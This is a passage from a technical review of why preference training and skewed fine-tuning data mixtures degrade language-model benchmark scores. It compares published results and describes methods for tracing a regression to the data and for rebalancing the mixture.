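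The size of these changes depends on whether the model's weights are compressed when it is tested. Yuan trained and tested the model with its weights compressed to four bits each. When Yuan applied the same trained changes to the uncompressed model, the log-probability of the rejected text had fallen by 5.9 per token (a factor of about 375 in probability) instead of 14.2. In the uncompressed model, the log-probability of the chosen text also dipped by 0.17 midway through training before recovering.

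On the uncompressed model, the correct answers to the test questions, which were not in the training data, became less likely on all three tasks. The average fall per token was about 14% for extraction, 65% for tool calls and 77% for routing. So the SFT term appears to have maintained the probability of the chosen responses in the dataset without fully protecting correct answers outside it.

The order of these falls in probability matches the order of the losses in accuracy, but the sizes do not. Tool-call answers lost nearly as much probability as routing labels, but tool-call accuracy fell by only 3.52 points, while routing accuracy fell by 30.16. A model that always picks its most probable next token makes an error only when another token becomes more probable than the correct one. For extraction, Yuan also tracked answers with a deliberately wrong company or section. These lost more probability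 than the correct answers in all eight runs, so the correct answer's average lead over them grew. Yuan did not make the same comparison for tool calls or routing.

### Does skew explain the pattern?

If skew in coverage were the whole explanation, tasks with pairs of their own would survive and tasks without them would suffer.

| Task | Examples in SFT | Preference pairs | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
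| Extraction | 0 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Tool calls | 276 | 171 | −3.52 |
| Routing | 130 | 0 | −30.16 |

Only routing clearly fits the idea that a task gets worse when the training data lacks examples of it. Extraction had no preference pairs and no SFT examples in its format, but its performance did not drop. Tool calls had plenty of both and still got slightly worse.

The design of the preference pairs may explain the tool-call losses. Each pair contrasted a right tool name with a wrong one and kept the arguments the same. Most of the 45 lost answers had the right tool but the wrong ticker, which is one of the arguments. Only 7 had the wrong tool, and 6 of those came from a single seed. Training on the pairs may have preserved the choice of tool but not the arguments. It may even have made the arguments worse, since every rejected call contained correct arguments that training made less likely.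 Yuan did not test this explanation, but it suggests that the number of pairs for a task is a poor measure of how well the data cover it.

Yuan suggests that differences in format may explain the losses. A routing answer is a label of a few tokens, which is very different from 200 words of analysis, and routing did worst in all eight runs. But JSON extraction is also very different from long prose, and it lost less than tool calls in six of the eight runs.

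Familiarity with the material is another possible explanation. At least 81 of the 160 extraction questions were about the same company and filing section as a preference pair, and at least 131 of the tool-call questions shared a ticker with one. The routing questions had no such overlap. Extraction also mostly involves copying details from a passage, while routing involves judging what kind of question someone has asked. Three tasks are too few to separate the effects of format, familiarity and difficulty.

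It is also unclear which part of the loss caused the damage. The SFT term trains the model on the chosen responses, 69% of which are long analyses, so it could cause the same kind of format specialisation as skewed SFT data. Its relative importance probably grew during the run, because at the final average margin of 6.7, the weight on a typical pair's preference gradient was about 0.001, while the coefficient on the SFT term was still 0.5. The rejected text may have caused the early collapse and the SFT term some of the later errors, or one of them may have caused both.

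Yuan reports that the losses and the format mismatch occur together but does not claim that one causes the other. The study covers one small model and three tasks, and it has no control run without the SFT term. Training updated only 0.034% of the model's parameters, in 8 of its 32 layers, and used artificial pairs that are easy to tell apart. Results could differ with natural human preferences, where the two responses are often similar.

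One of Yuan's predictions also failed. On pairs held out from training, the prose pairs should have had larger margins than the tool-call pairs at every checkpoint. Their margins were larger only at the last two checkpoints with compressed weights, and at none with uncompressed weights. On the training pairs, prose contributed more of the total margin, but the ratio was 3.65 to 1 with compressed weights and only 1.36 to 1 with uncompressed weights. Replacing some of the prose pairs with routing pairs would test skew more directly.

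### Arithmetic after training on chat preferences

Researchers have tested many times whether preference training on general chat makes a model worse at the school mathematics in GSM8K. They disagree about both the direction and the size of the effect.

Meng and colleagues trained four models with several preference methods. They started the two "Base" settings from checkpoints they had trained with SFT on UltraChat conversations, and the two "Instruct" settings from existing instruction-tuned models. Qu and colleagues also ran SFT on UltraChat, then trained on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of chat preferences. The table gives the SFT score in percent and the change from it in points. Besides DPO and SimPO, it includes CPO, which resembles DPO without a reference model but with an SFT term, and ORPO, which adds a comparison of odds to an SFT loss.

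| Source | Model | SFT score | DPO | SimPO | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SimPO* | Mistral-Base (7B) | 28.13 | −6.37 | −5.92 | +4.93 | +14.02 |
| *SimPO* | Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 40.49 | −0.16 | −5.24 | −1.75 | −3.64 |
| *SimPO* | Llama-3-Base (8B) | 46.32 | −7.65 | −14.78 | +0.61 | +3.72 |
| *SimPO* | Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | 68.69 | −18.88 | −17.97 | −1.29 | −4.10 |
| Qu and colleagues | Llama-3-Base (8B) | 49.20 | +5.77 | +3.34 | −0.98 | −4.85 |
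| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-Base (8B) | 82.18 | +2.28 | +2.66 | +1.37 | −14.70 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A change of a point or two could be sampling noise, but many of the changes here are far larger.

In Meng and colleagues' results, DPO lowered the GSM8K score in three settings and left it about the same in the fourth. Averaging over several benchmarks can hide these losses. For Llama-3-Base, GSM8K fell by 7.65 points after DPO, but the mean over six benchmarks rose from 62.30 to 63.51, mainly because the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by more than 8 points.

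The paper suggests that the falls may come from the choice of training data, the training settings, a mismatch between the chat templates used in training and testing, or a failure to make chosen responses more likely. CPO's results seem to favour the last explanation, since CPO has an SFT term and never lost more than 1.75 points. But CPO also improved chat performance less. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, DPO raised Mistral-Base's length-adjusted win rate from 8.4% to 15.1%, while CPO raised it only to 9.8%. A method that changes a model less will usually damage it less, whether or not it has a term that protects chosen responses.

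Meng and colleagues thought ORPO largely kept its performance because of its SFT loss. But ORPO still lost about 4 points on both Instruct models, and in Qu and colleagues' experiments it lost 14.70 points on Qwen3 while plain DPO gained 2.28. An SFT term therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its performance on a task outside the preference data.

### A disagreement about one model

Both papers report scores for Llama-3-8B after SFT on the same conversations. The scores for the SFT checkpoint are fairly close, at 46.32% and 49.20%, but after DPO one paper reports 38.67% and the other 54.97%. This 16-point gap is larger than almost any of the disputed effects.

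*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) provides a third set of figures. It introduces GAPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose margin shrinks sharply when the model's parameters change slightly. Its GSM8K comparison includes no SFT checkpoint, so any gain or loss can only be measured against a baseline from another paper.

| Llama-3-Base on GSM8K | SFT | DPO | SimPO | R-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
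| *SimPO* | 46.32 | 38.67 | 31.54 | 39.27 |
| Qu and colleagues | 49.20 | 54.97 | 52.54 | 39.58 |
| Cho and colleagues | Not reported | 55.5 | 53.0 | 54.9 |

For DPO and SimPO, Cho and colleagues' scores are within about half a point of Qu and colleagues'. These scores are gains over either SFT baseline, so two of the three sources find no loss from DPO on this model. GAPO scored 56.0%. The sources disagree differently on R-DPO, a variant that penalises length. Qu and colleagues' score agrees with the older paper's, while Cho and colleagues' is 15 points higher.

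Differences in scoring plausibly explain the main disagreement. Cho and colleagues followed the training recipe from *SimPO*, with the same learning rate and batch size for this model, but obtained much higher scores. Qu and colleagues also rescored Meng and colleagues' released models and describe the results as "highly similar", but they don't report the scores or say what they were similar to. If they mean their own table, the original drops in score came mostly from the evaluation, perhaps from the template mismatch that Meng and colleagues suspected. Publishing the models' responses would show whether they made arithmetic mistakes or wrote answers that the scoring program could not read.

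The same released models can appear to improve or regress after preference training, depending on the evaluation. Qu and colleagues tested them on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge because OpenAI had retired the original one. The score fell from 26.4% for the SFT checkpoint to 16.3% for the DPO model. Cho and colleagues list an increase from 3.3% to 15.9% for the same two stages of Llama-3-Base.

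The results agree better on Mistral-Instruct. Cho and colleagues report 41.8% after DPO and 36.6% after SimPO. Compared with the older paper's SFT score of 40.49%, DPO makes little difference and SimPO lowers the score by about 4 points, much as Meng and colleagues had found. Another variant, α-DPO, scored only 29.3%, 11 points below the same SFT score. Some preference methods probably harm this model's arithmetic, even if plain DPO does not.

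*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports scores of 33.58% for DPO and 37.68% for SFT, both starting from Mistral-Instruct. This compares two alternative kinds of training, so the lower DPO score is not strictly a regression from SFT. KTO, which trains on single responses labeled good or bad, scored 38.28% in the same comparison.

### Models that reason before answering

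Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, ran preference training on three models that DeepSeek had made by SFT on reasoning examples. These models write long reasoning before answering. The chat prompts again came from UltraFeedback, but each model wrote its own five responses to every prompt. A reward model ranked the responses by their final answers alone, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses.

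The study does not include GSM8K. These are averages over six harder mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Starting model | After SFT | SimPO | DPO | BVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.7 | 45.9 | 47.8 | 48.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.5 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 76.1 |

The paper proposes BVPO as an alternative to ordinary DPO for reasoning models. Ordinary DPO uses one sampled chain of reasoning per answer, which makes the gradient noisy. BVPO therefore mixes in a second DPO loss on answers the model gives with its reasoning switched off. Both methods raised the average for all three models, though several gains were about a point or less.

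These results do not directly contradict the falls on GSM8K, because the models, benchmarks and preference data all differ. The source of the responses may matter most. When a model writes both responses in a pair, both are already fairly likely under that model and in its usual style, so training is less likely to move it toward an unfamiliar format. The pairs also contain written-out reasoning, even though the prompts are ordinary chat. Zhu and colleagues did not train the same models on responses from other sources, so their study cannot separate these effects from the strength of the starting models.

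The recent experiments by Qu and colleagues, Cho and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues all used UltraFeedback, which Cho and colleagues describe as the standard data for the *SimPO* recipe too. With similar chat prompts, mathematics scores rose in some experiments and fell by as much as 19 points in others. A shortage of mathematics in the preference data therefore can't be enough on its own to cause a regression. It may still contribute in combination with a particular model or loss, but none of these studies varied the share of mathematics pairs while keeping the rest of the training fixed.

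## Tracing a regression to the data

A developer who suspects that the data caused a regression can work through five steps:

1. Find the training stage at which the score fell.
2. Count what that stage's data contain: rows, tokens, formats, response lengths, and how many responses include written-out reasoning.
3. Read the failures and work out which part of the data could have caused them.
4. Remove that part, or add what seems to be missing, and retrain.
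5. Check for other causes that would produce the same failures.

Retraining is the decisive step but also the most expensive, and some teams cannot afford it.

### Finding the stage and counting the data

The stage at which someone notices a loss may not be the one that caused it. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that scored lower on RULER, a test of working with long documents, after preference training. The team traced the loss to an earlier stage of training on reasoning data. It also mentioned that the preference data stopped at 24,000 tokens, which made them an obvious possible cause. In *The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face's longer account of the project, the team admits that it did not have RULER running until a few days before the release, which may be why it found the problem so late.

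The playbook also shows how to count a mixture. This is the first one the team tried for SFT.

| Dataset | Written-out reasoning | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversations | No | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Chats with system messages | No | 35.2% | 28.2% |
| Precise instructions | No | 31.0% | 17.5% |
| Everyday conversations, answers by Qwen3-32B | Yes | 2.1% | 4.1% |
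| Chats with system messages, answers by Qwen3-32B | Yes | 28.4% | 38.6% |
| s1k-1.1 (hard reasoning problems) | Yes | 0.9% | 10.8% |

Examples with reasoning make up 31% of the rows but 53% of the tokens. The playbook's overall mean of 2,131.5 tokens per example can also mislead, because it weights the six datasets equally, so the 835 examples in s1k-1.1 count as much as 33,997 chats. Dividing all 76.1 million tokens by all 96,555 examples gives a mean of 788 tokens. A median is also useful because a few very long responses hardly affect it.

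Hugging Face recommends balancing a mixture by tokens. That makes sense when the loss weights all tokens equally, but counting rows can reveal problems that don't show up in token counts.

The failures suggest what else to count in the data. When the team fine-tuned an earlier model on WebInstruct, a dataset that had looked excellent, the model answered greetings such as "How are you?" with equations. The team concluded that too much of the data was scientific and built a dataset of everyday conversations.

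Counts can't establish a cause, though. *Watch the Weights* (2025) estimates that mathematics made up 4.84% of the SFT data and 7.74% of the preference data for an OLMo model. That model solved only 8.5% of GSM8K problems, while Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 80.6%. The two models had different pre-training, so the fine-tuning data may not have caused the gap, but including mathematics in the mixture didn't guarantee a good score.

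### Two models that failed differently

*CantoneseLLM v2* follows a regression through every stage of post-training. The team adapted two Qwen3 base models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, to Cantonese. It first trained them on 784 million tokens of text, much of it Cantonese or related to Hong Kong. It then subtracted the weights of the original Qwen3 base models from those of the Qwen3 chat models and added the difference to the weights of its Cantonese models. The merged models could follow instructions without further training, and the team started SFT from them.

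These are average scores on HKCanto-Eval, a multiple-choice benchmark with five parts.

| Checkpoint | 8B model | Change | 30B model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged model | 69.51 | | 74.36 | |
| After SFT | 48.99 | −20.52 | 61.90 | −12.46 |
| After DPO | 59.18 | +10.19 | 64.17 | +2.27 |
| After reinforcement learning | 62.80 | +3.62 | 73.16 | +8.99 |

The average score collapsed here, unlike in the cases where gains on other tasks hid a drop on one. The SFT stage clearly caused the collapse. The training curves didn't show the problem, because the loss on held-out examples fell steadily in both SFT runs.

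The SFT mixture had 74,865 rows and 177.4 million tokens.

| Type of data | Share of rows | Share of tokens | Reasoning, as a share of its tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantonese instructions and dialogue | 49.1% | 29.3% | 31.5% |
| Reasoning data from other models, half of it translated into Cantonese | 29.5% | 32.6% | 46.9% |
| Replay (code and multilingual instructions) | 21.4% | 38.2% | 72.6% |
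| **All** | **100%** | **100%** | **52.2%** |

With more than half the tokens devoted to reasoning, a shortage of reasoning seems unlikely. Both models nevertheless reasoned badly after training on it.

**The 8B model often skipped reasoning.** The team wanted Qwen3-8B to keep its two modes, with and without reasoning, so it replaced the reasoning with an empty block in 25% of the rows in the 8B model's copy of the data. When the team later sampled four responses from the model to each of 60,850 prompts, 64.5% of the responses contained no reasoning.

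Counting tokens would not have revealed the problem, because reasoning still made up roughly 45% of the tokens left after the deletion removed about 23 million. Counting rows shows that one example in four trained the model to skip reasoning.

It isn't obvious why a quarter of the rows would affect nearly two thirds of the responses. The team suggests that an empty block is so short and predictable that the model learned it easily. Its position probably mattered too. Qwen's software normally puts the empty block in the prompt when a user switches reasoning off, but in the training data it was part of the response, so the model learned to write it unprompted.

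**The 30B model's reasoning became short or endless.** Its copy of the data kept all the reasoning, but on eight test prompts the model's reasoning averaged 158 tokens after SFT, compared with 1,442 for the merged model.

Reasoning in the training data averaged 1,237 tokens, with a median of 604, and its length differed sharply by language. Two replay datasets with no Chinese characters averaged 3,336 and 2,635 tokens and supplied 53% of the reasoning tokens. Reasoning averaged only 138 tokens in the Cantonese translation examples and 699 in the other Cantonese data. The team also duplicated most of the Cantonese instruction rows, so the model trained on those six times and on everything else three times.

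The 30B model seems to have learned the reasoning lengths in its training data. On prompts from that data, its reasoning averaged 1,123 tokens with a median of 631, close to the figures for the data itself.

Short reasoning is a less convincing explanation for the lower benchmark score. On HKCanto-Eval, 24.9% of the 30B model's responses reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. The model would reach an answer, write "but wait" and return to the same answer, repeating this until it ran out of tokens. A higher limit would probably have let few of these responses finish, since two thirds of all responses finished within 1,000 tokens and only 0.1% took between 4,000 and 8,000.

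On the MMLU part of the benchmark, 33.7% of responses hit the limit. If all of those counted as wrong, the fine-tuned model got about 87% of the remaining questions right, while the merged model had scored 80.7% on the full set. The questions it finished may have been easier, but endless loops could account for the whole MMLU loss. The merged model already had trouble stopping on about 4% of these questions before SFT, and the team does not explain how short training examples would raise that share to a third.

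The scores by subject also suggest that lost knowledge did not cause the regression. The 30B model fell by 23 points on MMLU but by only 1.2 on Hong Kong culture. The team describes the model's linguistics score as holding up, although it fell from 55.0 to 47.5.

The team measured the failures and the contents of the mixture but only inferred the link between them. It ran each post-training stage once per model, tried no other settings for SFT, and never retrained the 8B model with the deleted reasoning restored. The 30B model was trained with its reasoning data included, but it is a poor control because it also had a different starting model, training software and batch size. The 30B model still left out its reasoning in 13.2% of responses, so some empty blocks appeared even without the deletion.

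The team says it lacked the computing resources to retrain. The original SFT run for the 8B model took 47 GPU-hours, and the reinforcement learning that later repaired part of the damage took 441.

### Preference pairs that rewarded longer answers

The team used DPO to bring the reasoning back. Each SFT model wrote four responses to a prompt, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash graded them. The team scored each response by combining its grade with the language of its reasoning and the lengths of its reasoning and final answer. A high-scoring response became the chosen one only if its final answer was also longer than the rejected one.

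For the 8B model, 88.1% of the 12,204 pairs contrasted a response that included reasoning with one that didn't, which matched the fault the team had found. The model then reasoned on all eight test prompts, and its score rose on every part of the benchmark. This is good evidence that missing reasoning caused much of the loss, although the pairs also differed in length and quality. It doesn't show that the deleted rows caused the reasoning to go missing.

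Only 1.3% of the 30B model's 14,679 pairs differed in this way. Its MMLU score rose by 15.93 points as the share of responses that hit the limit fell from 33.7% to 7.9%. The other four parts of the benchmark changed by between −2.30 and +0.50 points.

DPO also made a format failure worse. The benchmark's system prompt, which comes before the question, instructed the model to reply with only a letter. The merged model did so 99% of the time, the SFT model 70% and the DPO model 10%. The paper doesn't give the model size for these figures, though the surrounding discussion concerns the 30B model.

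The team blames its method of selecting pairs, which favoured longer responses and gave no credit for following format instructions. In the 30B model's pairs, chosen answers averaged 1,861 tokens and rejected ones 880. The grading model also did not receive the system prompt, so it could not penalise responses that ignored it. But the team did not train a model on pairs selected without the length rule, so this explanation is also an inference.

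The effect of missing option letters on the scores is uncertain. On questions about Hong Kong law, the 30B model's score fell from 89.29% to 77.38%, and 29 of its 84 replies did not start with an option letter. The scorer still marked 65 replies correct. Only 55 replies started with a letter, so the scorer must have marked at least 10 of the others correct.

### What reinforcement learning recovered

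The last stage rewarded answers that a program could check. A response received no reward unless it began with exactly one non-empty reasoning block, and it lost most or all of its reward if the reasoning was in the wrong language. The models were trained first on GSM8K problems, then on six kinds of task, including instruction following and structured output.

After training, the 30B model scored 1.20 points below its merged version and the 8B model scored 6.71 points below. Both models now reasoned in Cantonese, which the merged models had not done reliably, but these scores don't measure that improvement.

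After reinforcement learning, the 30B model's benchmark average was 11.26 points higher than after SFT, but its reasoning on the eight test prompts was almost the same length, averaging 155 tokens compared with 158. This weakens the case against short reasoning, although eight prompts are very few and the model may have reasoned at greater length on the benchmark. Stopping properly and answering in the right form probably mattered more than the length of the reasoning, but the training changed too many things at once to separate their effects.

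### Removing one source at a time

Retraining without a suspect source gives much more direct evidence. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 939,000 prompts, then repeated the training with one type of data removed each time:

- WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots
- safety data, which teach the model when to refuse
- "persona" data, in which a language model wrote mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks from the viewpoint of invented people
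- mathematics data

| Benchmark | Full mixture | Without WildChat | Without safety | Without persona | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.1 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 62.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 45.2 | 45.5 | 48.9 | 47.1 |
| PopQA (facts) | 29.3 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 67.9 | 65.6 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 86.2 | 85.3 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
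| HumanEval+ (code) | 81.4 | 80.7 | 79.6 | 79.0 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 64.1 |
| DROP | 61.3 | 59.3 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 31.8 | 32.6 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 53.6 | 70.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 7.5 | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.0 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 95.2 | 74.7 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| **Average** | **60.1** | **58.9** | **58.0** | **58.6** | **58.2** |

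Removing one kind of data mainly hurt the skill that data was meant to teach, and most other scores barely changed. Without the mathematics data, GSM8K fell by 12.1 points and MATH by 8.0. Without the safety data, the safety score fell by 18.4. IFEval fell by 19.2 without the persona data, which included instructions built from the same types of constraint that IFEval tests.

Small differences in the table are harder to interpret. Five training runs on the full mixture, each with a different random seed, had averages between 59.8 and 60.1, so the falls of 1.2 to 2.1 points in the average are probably real. But Lambert and colleagues report this range only for the average, and scores on single benchmarks usually vary more. The full-mixture column also comes from the best of the five runs, which gives it a slight advantage.

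A small change in score after removing a source also doesn't prove that the source has little effect. The persona data included about 220,000 mathematics prompts, yet removing them lowered MATH by only 1.4 points and raised GSM8K slightly. The roughly 114,000 mathematics prompts from other sources may have been enough to maintain the scores. Removing all the mathematics data at once showed that the scores did depend on it.

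The TruthfulQA score fell while most other benchmark scores rose. A Llama model trained on the team's older Tülu 2 mixture scored 49.4, and one trained on the new mixture scored 46.8, while the overall average rose from 48.3 to 60.1. Removing the persona data raised the TruthfulQA score by 2.1 points, so those data may have contributed to the drop.

Lambert and colleagues also trained on samples of different sizes from the new mixture, keeping its proportions the same, and TruthfulQA scores still fell as the samples grew. Skew alone can't explain that fall, because the balance did not change. Larger samples also mean more training steps, so the cause could be the amount of data or the length of training. DPO later raised the score to 56.1, well above the score after SFT on either mixture.

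The team also tried adding sources to its preference data. Pairs aimed at precise instructions improved IFEval, but pairs aimed at mathematics and code did not improve the benchmarks they targeted and slightly lowered the average. Adding mathematics pairs may therefore not repair a loss in arithmetic after DPO.

### Making the comparison fair

Removing a source usually shrinks the dataset as well as changing its balance. Mathematics made up about 36% of the Tülu 3 prompts, so removing all of it would also shorten training considerably unless other data replaced it. *mSFT* (2026) shows that leaving out even a small part of a mixture can change the best time to stop training for the remaining tasks. A task's score may therefore change because the new run stopped too early or too late for that task. Saving several checkpoints from each run makes this easier to spot.

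*Davinci-Tool* (2026) compares six mixtures of data for teaching models to use software tools. The mixtures differ in both source and size, so the paper does not attribute the differences in results to any single source. Some pairs of sources did worse than one of the two alone, but all three sources together did best. Testing each source separately would not have predicted this.

One way to control for dataset size is to use the same recipe in every trial. For a stage before SFT, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) took half of each trial's data from the previous mixture and half from the new source, using smaller models and shorter runs to save compute. *Olmo 3* (2025) saved compute during reinforcement learning by training on one dataset at a time from an intermediate SFT checkpoint and tracking scores for the first 500 to 1,000 steps. Short trials can miss damage that builds up slowly,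 so developers still need to confirm the results on the full mixture.

### Tracing individual examples

Data attribution methods try to identify the training examples behind a given output without retraining the model to test each possibility. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), for instance, uses gradients of the model's internal representations to trace harmful or false responses to the training data.

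These methods are probably least reliable for the kind of skew that causes format failures, because a skewed format typically appears in thousands of similar examples, each of which has little effect on its own. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests the methods by fine-tuning models on invented facts, so that the responsible documents are known in advance. Repeated documents and distracting ones consistently made the methods less accurate.

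Even when a method finds relevant data, removing it can do harm. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment on toxic output from a small model. Removing the 10% of documents that the method ranked most responsible cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents cut it by 33%, but worsened the model's perplexity by 21% and its score on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, by 13%. The paper recommends running a limited trial before any large change to the data and checking every important score, so that a gain on one isn't allowed to offset an unacceptable loss on another.

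### Causes outside the mixture

A data mixture that looks well balanced can still be damaged before it reaches the model. While chatting with an early version of SmolLM3, Hugging Face's team discovered that a bug in their processing code had deleted every system message from the training data. Counting the original files would not have revealed this, so an audit should use the text that enters training.

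Lambert and colleagues noticed that models trained with their own code scored lower than models trained elsewhere, and traced most of the gap to the loss-averaging bug that distorts a mixture's effective shares. Scores can also drop because the data contains wrong answers, the learning rate is too high, or training runs too long. In one of the mixtures tested for *NebulaExp-8B*, 7.1% of the examples failed an answer check.

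Which model wrote the responses also matters. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) compares SFT on responses from two sources: Qwen3-14B and a version of the model being trained that had already undergone reinforcement learning. Both sets raised mathematics scores to about the level that reinforcement learning had reached. On general reasoning, the related model's responses worked better, even though Qwen3-14B was the stronger model. A blend of 70% of the data from the related model and 30% from Qwen3-14B did best on both kinds of task. An audit should therefore record which model wrote each response, as well as its subject and format.

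## Changing the mixture

A developer who has traced a regression to skewed data can try to repair it by changing the data mixture. The options range from adding examples in the missing format to fitting a mathematical model of the whole mixture. The more elaborate methods need more training runs, and most are designed to improve average performance across a set of tasks, which may not include the one that got worse.

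### Adding the missing format

The simplest repair needs only a diagnosis and some suitable examples. Ishida, Luong and colleagues (2026), in *AutoIndexer*, tried it while training Qwen3-8B to go back and edit its own output. They first fine-tuned on instruction datasets in which every prompt made a single request. Scores then fell on benchmarks whose prompts pack several solved examples and the real question into one turn. The team added two kinds of data:

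- Prompts packed with solved examples, about 9% of the mixture. They had five examples for GSM8K and three for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, just as in the tests.
- Raw web text and Python code like that used in pre-training, about 7%.

The raw text's influence was probably greater than its 7% share, because training computed the loss on all of its tokens but only on the response tokens of the instruction data.

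Ishida and colleagues give no scores from before this change, so its effect is unknown. But they compare the original Qwen3-8B with two models fine-tuned on the final mixture. One is an ordinary language model, and the other is AutoIndexer, which was trained with half of its examples in the form of edits.

| Benchmark (solved examples in the prompt) | Original Qwen3-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | AutoIndexer |
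|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (0) | 90.61 | 90.70 | 90.61 |
| MMLU-Pro (0) | 42.38 | 47.90 | 47.90 |
| GPQA-Diamond (5) | 35.35 | 30.81 | 30.81 |
| GSM8K (5) | 86.96 | 82.11 | 80.67 |
| MATH-500 (4) | 52.20 | 49.20 | 49.00 |
| HumanEval (0) | 83.54 | 73.17 | 75.61 |
| MBPP (3) | 67.40 | 7.60 | 64.00 |

The ordinary model lost almost 60 points on MBPP, one of the two benchmarks that the packed prompts imitated. Ishida and colleagues suggest that the original model had benefited from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which their own training lacked. That could explain losses of a few points, but not why two models trained on the same data ended up 56 points apart. A loss of almost 60 points on one coding benchmark and 10 on another looks more like a format failure. The models may also never have been trained on the packed prompts, which appear in the description of the mixture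 but not in the table of its sources.

ZTE had more success with *NebulaExp-8B*, whose IFEval score rose from 77.08 to 82.26 after the team added instruction-following examples. *NebulaExp-8B* doesn't report how many examples the team added or that version's other scores. Later versions, which also had more code and a different sampling method, reached up to 26.95 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 23.65, but had modestly lower averages. The team presented the version without the extra examples as its main result because it had the highest average.

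ZTE also repaired a format failure while developing a separate model that reasons at length. After training on mathematics alone, an early version scored only 14.83 on LiveCodeBench. The team read the responses and found that the code was often too badly formatted for the scoring program to extract. Adding code examples largely solved the problem. Until then, the team had been reluctant to use more mathematics because of the low score. The best mixture it eventually found was 60% mathematics.

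A developer can also add data before a regression appears. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) uses a model's internal features to predict which subjects fine-tuning will affect most. In the paper, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on LIMO, a small set of mathematics problems, shifted scores most in engineering and least in law. Adding 220 questions from these two subjects, split according to the predicted shifts, balanced the model's performance across them. The model itself generated the answers to these questions before fine-tuning. But the questions came from the same benchmark as the test, which makes this an unusually favourable case.

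### What replay protects

Replay is a more general remedy for when many tasks have got slightly worse or the developer can't tell what is missing. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) finds that replay and introducing the new task's data earlier in training each significantly reduce forgetting, measured by the loss on ordinary web text. Replay can also help with the new task. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), the same research found that replay made the target data up to 2.06 times as efficient in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning.

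Replay can reduce forgetting without slowing training. Lowering the learning rate also reduces forgetting, but training then takes more steps. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), models trained with replay and a high learning rate reached the target loss in fewer steps with little forgetting.

As *Replay on Demand* (2026) warns, replay can protect only the knowledge that the replayed data represent, and this is its main limitation. Alibaba has not released Qwen's pre-training data, so the Qwen experiments replayed a public corpus from Nvidia. Forgetting still fell substantially, but loss on held-out text became a less reliable guide to task performance. Ordinary web text is also unlikely to contain many requests to software tools or prompts with five solved problems, so a developer who wants to preserve those formats should probably replay examples of them.

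### Setting proportions by experiment

Adding data raises the question of how much of each kind to use. ZTE answered it for its general model with a method it calls gain-based mixing:

1. Train separate models on mathematics, code and general text.
2. Calculate how far each model's average benchmark score exceeds Qwen3-8B's.
3. Divide the final 150,000 examples among the three domains in proportion to these gains.

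ZTE used 44,000 mathematics, 17,000 code and 89,000 general examples, but its published averages don't produce that split. The code-only model averaged 54.87, slightly below Qwen3-8B's 55.01, so a split strictly proportional to the gains would have no code examples, about 41,000 mathematics examples and about 109,000 general ones. ZTE may have smoothed the shares or calculated the gains from other trial models.

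ZTE compared gain-based mixing with two alternatives at the same total size. Semantic clustering sorted the data into 5,000 groups by meaning and gave each domain a share based on the number of groups it covered. Semantic deduplication removed examples with nearly the same meaning and mixed the rest. Gain-based mixing had the highest average, but the paper gives few figures for the others. It reports that deduplication lowered the LiveCodeBench score to 19.46, and ZTE suspects that near-duplicates can provide a useful training signal.

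Gain-based mixing needs one trial run per domain, and each trial run here is at least two thirds as large as the final run. The method's main weakness is that it relies on an average. Suppose a developer weights ten benchmarks equally, nine for reasoning and one for following instructions, and trial runs produce these changes.

| Training data | Change on each reasoning benchmark | Change on instruction following | Average gain | Share of 100,000 examples |
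|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | +6 | −4 | 5.0 | 50,000 |
| Mathematics | +5 | −5 | 4.0 | 40,000 |
| Instructions | 0 | +10 | 1.0 | 10,000 |

The instruction data produce the largest gain on any benchmark but get only 10% of the budget. The other 90% goes to data that make instruction following worse. If the instruction examples also lowered the score on each reasoning benchmark by one point, their average gain would drop to 0.1 and their allocation to about 1,100.

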